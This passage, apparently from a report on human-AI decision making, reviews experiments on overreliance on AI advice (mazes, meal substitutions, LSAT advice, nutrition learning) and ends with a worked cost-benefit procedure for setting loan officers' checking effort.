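Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 crowd workers, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, usually with an accuracy of about 80 percent. Some participants saw only this suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the mistake.

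The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of three sizes. In the second, another 170 people received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". In the fourth, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other.

The paper reports model estimates instead of percentages. Their size suggests they are log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, so the table converts them to odds. The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals.

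| Comparison | Maze size | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, compared with drawn path | 10 × 10 | 1.2 times as high (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Suggestion only, compared with drawn path | 25 × 25 | 2.5 times as high (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Suggestion only, compared with drawn path | 50 × 50 | 5.7 times as high (2.4 to 15.8) |
| Written directions, compared with drawn path | 25 × 25 | 5.1 times as high (1.7 to 16.1) |
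| Written directions, compared with drawn path | 50 × 50 | 5.1 times as high (2.0 to 13.1) |
| 1-cent bonus, compared with 50-cent bonus | 50 × 50 | 2.5 times as high (1.5 to 4.3) |

The drawn path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where it made the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion 5.7 times lower. Someone who would otherwise accept a wrong suggestion half of the time would accept it 15 percent of the time. Written directions were no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because following them was almost as tiring as solving the maze. The paper concludes that the path made no difference in the smallest mazes, but the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

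A third, exploratory experiment tested how far overreliance could fall. Fifteen people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. This supports the idea that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but the design is not practical, because software that can detect the crossed wall could withhold the answer instead.

The fifth experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. In each round, the 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 17 credits more for the drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more for the drawn path than for written directions. The direction of these results fits the account, but the amounts are rough, because under the adjustment rule printed in the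 paper, even someone who always chose the explanation would appear to give up only 67 credits.

The maze results are strong evidence that the effort of checking matters, but the researchers chose mazes because they make this effort easy to vary. They had earlier cut short two studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages, because the effects did not look large. They suggest that the task was too easy because people could skim even the long passages. That may be true, but it is a weakness of the account that almost any disappointing result can be blamed on a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. A fair test would measure beforehand how much effort the task and the explanation each require.

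Loan forecasts are also much harder to verify than a path through a maze. If the officer catches only 10 percent of wrong forecasts by reading a feature attribution carefully, instead of 60 percent, the expected gain in the first example falls from 12 cents to 2. Making the attribution easier to read would then not help much, because the officer would still have little reason to read it.

### Making users think before they accept

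Designers can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of making answers easier to check. These interventions are called cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 crowd workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a low-carbohydrate substitute that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time and explained its suggested replacements. One forcing design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third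 made them click a button to request it. In the simple designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.

| Result | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

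Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than they would have alone. Forcing also left total accuracy almost unchanged, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right to offset the improvement when it was wrong. The averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

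Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but did not rate them significantly lower on trust or preference, and found the task about equally difficult.

The paper also reports that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. People who noticed the AI's mistakes had good reason to trust it less, so this does not prove that useful interventions are unpopular.

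### Interventions for language models

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to make people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. The first was a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. The second highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to infer it from the model's argument.

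In the experiment, 400 people answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice that was good or bad about equally often. The table shows the results for the logic questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and show d′, which measures how well people told good advice from bad, and c, which measures their reluctance to accept advice.

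| Intervention | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer both made people significantly better at resisting bad advice, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often. Neither intervention significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured as the acceptance rate for good advice divided by the rate for bad advice.

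Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that the disclaimer works, because it was the only significant result in 12 tests of the ratio across the interventions and tasks. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

Asking for extra effort can backfire. When the advice about the jars left out the answer, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved towards helpful advice at all fell from 91 to 67 percent, and people spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first answer. If following an argument takes more work than it seems worth, people may ignore good advice along with the bad.

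Participants in every group answered on their own before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing function, so the interventions might affect people differently if they see the advice immediately.

Small interventions can also change how much people rely on AI when writing. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people wrote short essays with an AI's help. Seeing an overview of values attributed to the AI before writing reduced the share of AI-written text by an average of 20 percent. The essays had no right answers, so the study doesn't show whether relying on the AI less was more appropriate.

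### Helping users learn

Effort can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the current decision, because what users learn may improve later ones. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) measured this kind of learning in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Three questions depended on each nutrition fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. People answered the first without help, the second with an AI's help and the third without help. The difference in accuracy between the first and third showed how much they had learned.

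The scores below are averages of the improvement as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. The comparison group in each experiment had no AI and learned only whether its answers were right.

| What people saw on the second question | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after answering alone (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
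| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved people's answers while they had help, but only people given an explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than the comparison group. They had to work out which meal the explanation supported, so they couldn't skip it and copy an answer. A replication with either 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both figures) had the same main results.

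Having people answer on their own first did not increase learning, although it was one of the designs that had reduced overreliance in the 2021 experiment. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may lead people to think harder about what they already know without studying the AI's explanation more closely. A bank may therefore need different designs depending on whether it wants to help its officers resist bad forecasts or to train them.

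The AI was always right in these experiments, so they can't show whether removing the recommendation reduces overreliance. People who study a wrong explanation closely might learn something false. The researchers also tested learning only minutes later, with simple facts that nearly gave away the answer. An officer who sees a list of attributions without the total can add up the points in seconds and learn very little.

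Tim Miller proposed a more demanding alternative in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system would give evidence for and against whatever hypotheses the user wants to consider, instead of recommending an answer. A two-sided explanation also includes arguments for and against an answer, but the AI chooses that answer. In Miller's approach, the officer might start with her own suspicion that the new job makes the loan too risky, then ask what evidence supports or contradicts it.

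One way to calculate such evidence is to compare how common it is under each hypothesis:

weight of evidence = ln(share of defaulters with this feature / share of repayers with this feature)

If 30 percent of past defaulters and 10 percent of borrowers who repaid had missed two payments, then two missed payments have a weight of ln(30/10) = 1.1 in favour of default. If 20 percent of defaulters and 40 percent of borrowers who repaid had savings like the applicant's, the savings have a weight of ln(20/40) = −0.7, so they count against default.

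Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested this approach in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations or with explanations alone, though they underrelied slightly more than people who saw recommendations. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that busy officers would keep coming up with hypotheses after hundreds of files. An officer might also look only for evidence that supports her first impression, so the screen should always show the evidence on both sides.

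### Differences between users

Some people enjoy hard thinking more than others. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". The evidence is inconsistent on whether it is a good basis for deciding how much effort to ask of each user.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition. It reduced overreliance significantly in this group, from 77 to 57 percent, while the fall from 50 to 37 percent in the other group was not significant. But the share who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong rose by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 percent in the first group and from 9 to 26 percent in the second. The researchers reported no direct test of whether the groups benefited differently, so the case for a difference is weak. People with a high need for cognition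 trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones, while the others rated both about the same.

In Gajos and Mamykina's study, people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations without recommendations (0.39, compared with 0.26). But Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that the trait changed the effect of explanations in the hardest mazes. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition in their loan experiment. They suggest the trait may matter less in more complex tasks.

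Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, later reanalysed part of these data together with a hiring study. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, feature attributions were associated with less overreliance than rules or summaries of the model among people with a low need for cognition, and with more among the others. This result rests on 133 decisions (p = 0.041), so it would be premature for a bank to assign explanations to its officers based on a personality test.

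Expertise is a more obvious reason to vary explanations. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant for business software that gave novices more examples, detail and step-by-step instructions, and gave experts short answers with more technical terms. The analysis covers 13 people, who answered eight exam questions in ten minutes with the personalized version and eight with the standard one.

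With personalised help, average ratings on seven-point scales rose from 5.00 to 5.31 for mental demand and from 3.69 to 3.84 for frustration, but fell by about 0.15 points each for effort and time pressure. Scores on questions where people used the assistant rose from 58 to 62 percent. With so few participants, all of these differences could be chance. The longer answers may still have been a burden for novices working under time pressure. When four of these novices later compared answers without that pressure, they preferred the personalised ones about 80 percent of the time.

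The study also shows a danger in using software to infer a user's expertise. Novices often copied the wording of the exam questions, so their own questions were long and full of technical terms. Software that classified users by their vocabulary would have labelled these novices as experts and given them the answers they were least able to follow. Li and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the answers themselves. The bank could do this by offering a short explanation with a button for more detail.

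### Setting the level of effort

These results suggest a procedure for deciding when to ask officers for more effort. It works best when applied separately to each group of similar cases, because under a single rule for every forecast, officers would spend too much time on some and too little on others.

1. **Put a cost on each mistake.** Estimate separately what it costs to accept a wrong forecast and to reject a right one.
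2. **Estimate the error rate for each group of cases.** The bank might group forecasts by the AI's confidence, the size of the loan and the applicant's type of work.
3. **Make checking easier first.** Put the payment record beside the claim about missed payments, remove anything that officers don't use, and then measure how many errors they still miss.
4. **Test any extra demand on a random half of the officers.** Measure how many more wrong forecasts they reject, how many more right ones they reject, and how much time they need.
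5. **Calculate the net gain for each group.** Multiply the changes in step 4 by the costs and error rates, then subtract the cost of the officers' time.

Suppose the bank considers making officers answer before they see the forecast. In a trial, officers reject 16 percentage points more of the wrong forecasts and 5 points more of the right ones, roughly the changes in the 2021 meal experiment. Each mistake costs $600, and the extra work takes three minutes of an officer's time, worth $2.

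| Group | Error rate | Gain from errors caught | Loss from right forecasts rejected | Net gain per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 5% | $4.80 | $28.50 | −$25.70 |
| AI unsure | 35% | $33.60 | $19.50 | +$12.10 |

The demand is worthwhile only when the AI is unsure. Its main drawback is that officers reject some good forecasts, and the time it takes hardly matters here. Leaving time aside, the error rate has to exceed 0.05 / (0.16 + 0.05) = 24 percent for the demand to do more good than harm. If accepting a wrong forecast is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 9 percent.

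6. **Fit the demand to the time available.** If officers can't give extra attention to every file with a positive net gain, they should start with those that have the largest gain per minute. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest using forcing in only a small share of cases, where it is likely to improve the decision.
7. **Adjust for the user.** Trainees may need more background and more time, and any officer should be able to open or close the details. The results of step 4 are a better guide than a personality questionnaire.
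8. **Repeat the test after a few months.** Officers may have stopped noticing a warning, or learned enough to need less help. The bank should also have someone check a random sample of confident forecasts in full, because its estimate of the error rate would otherwise miss mistakes that nobody had a reason to look for.
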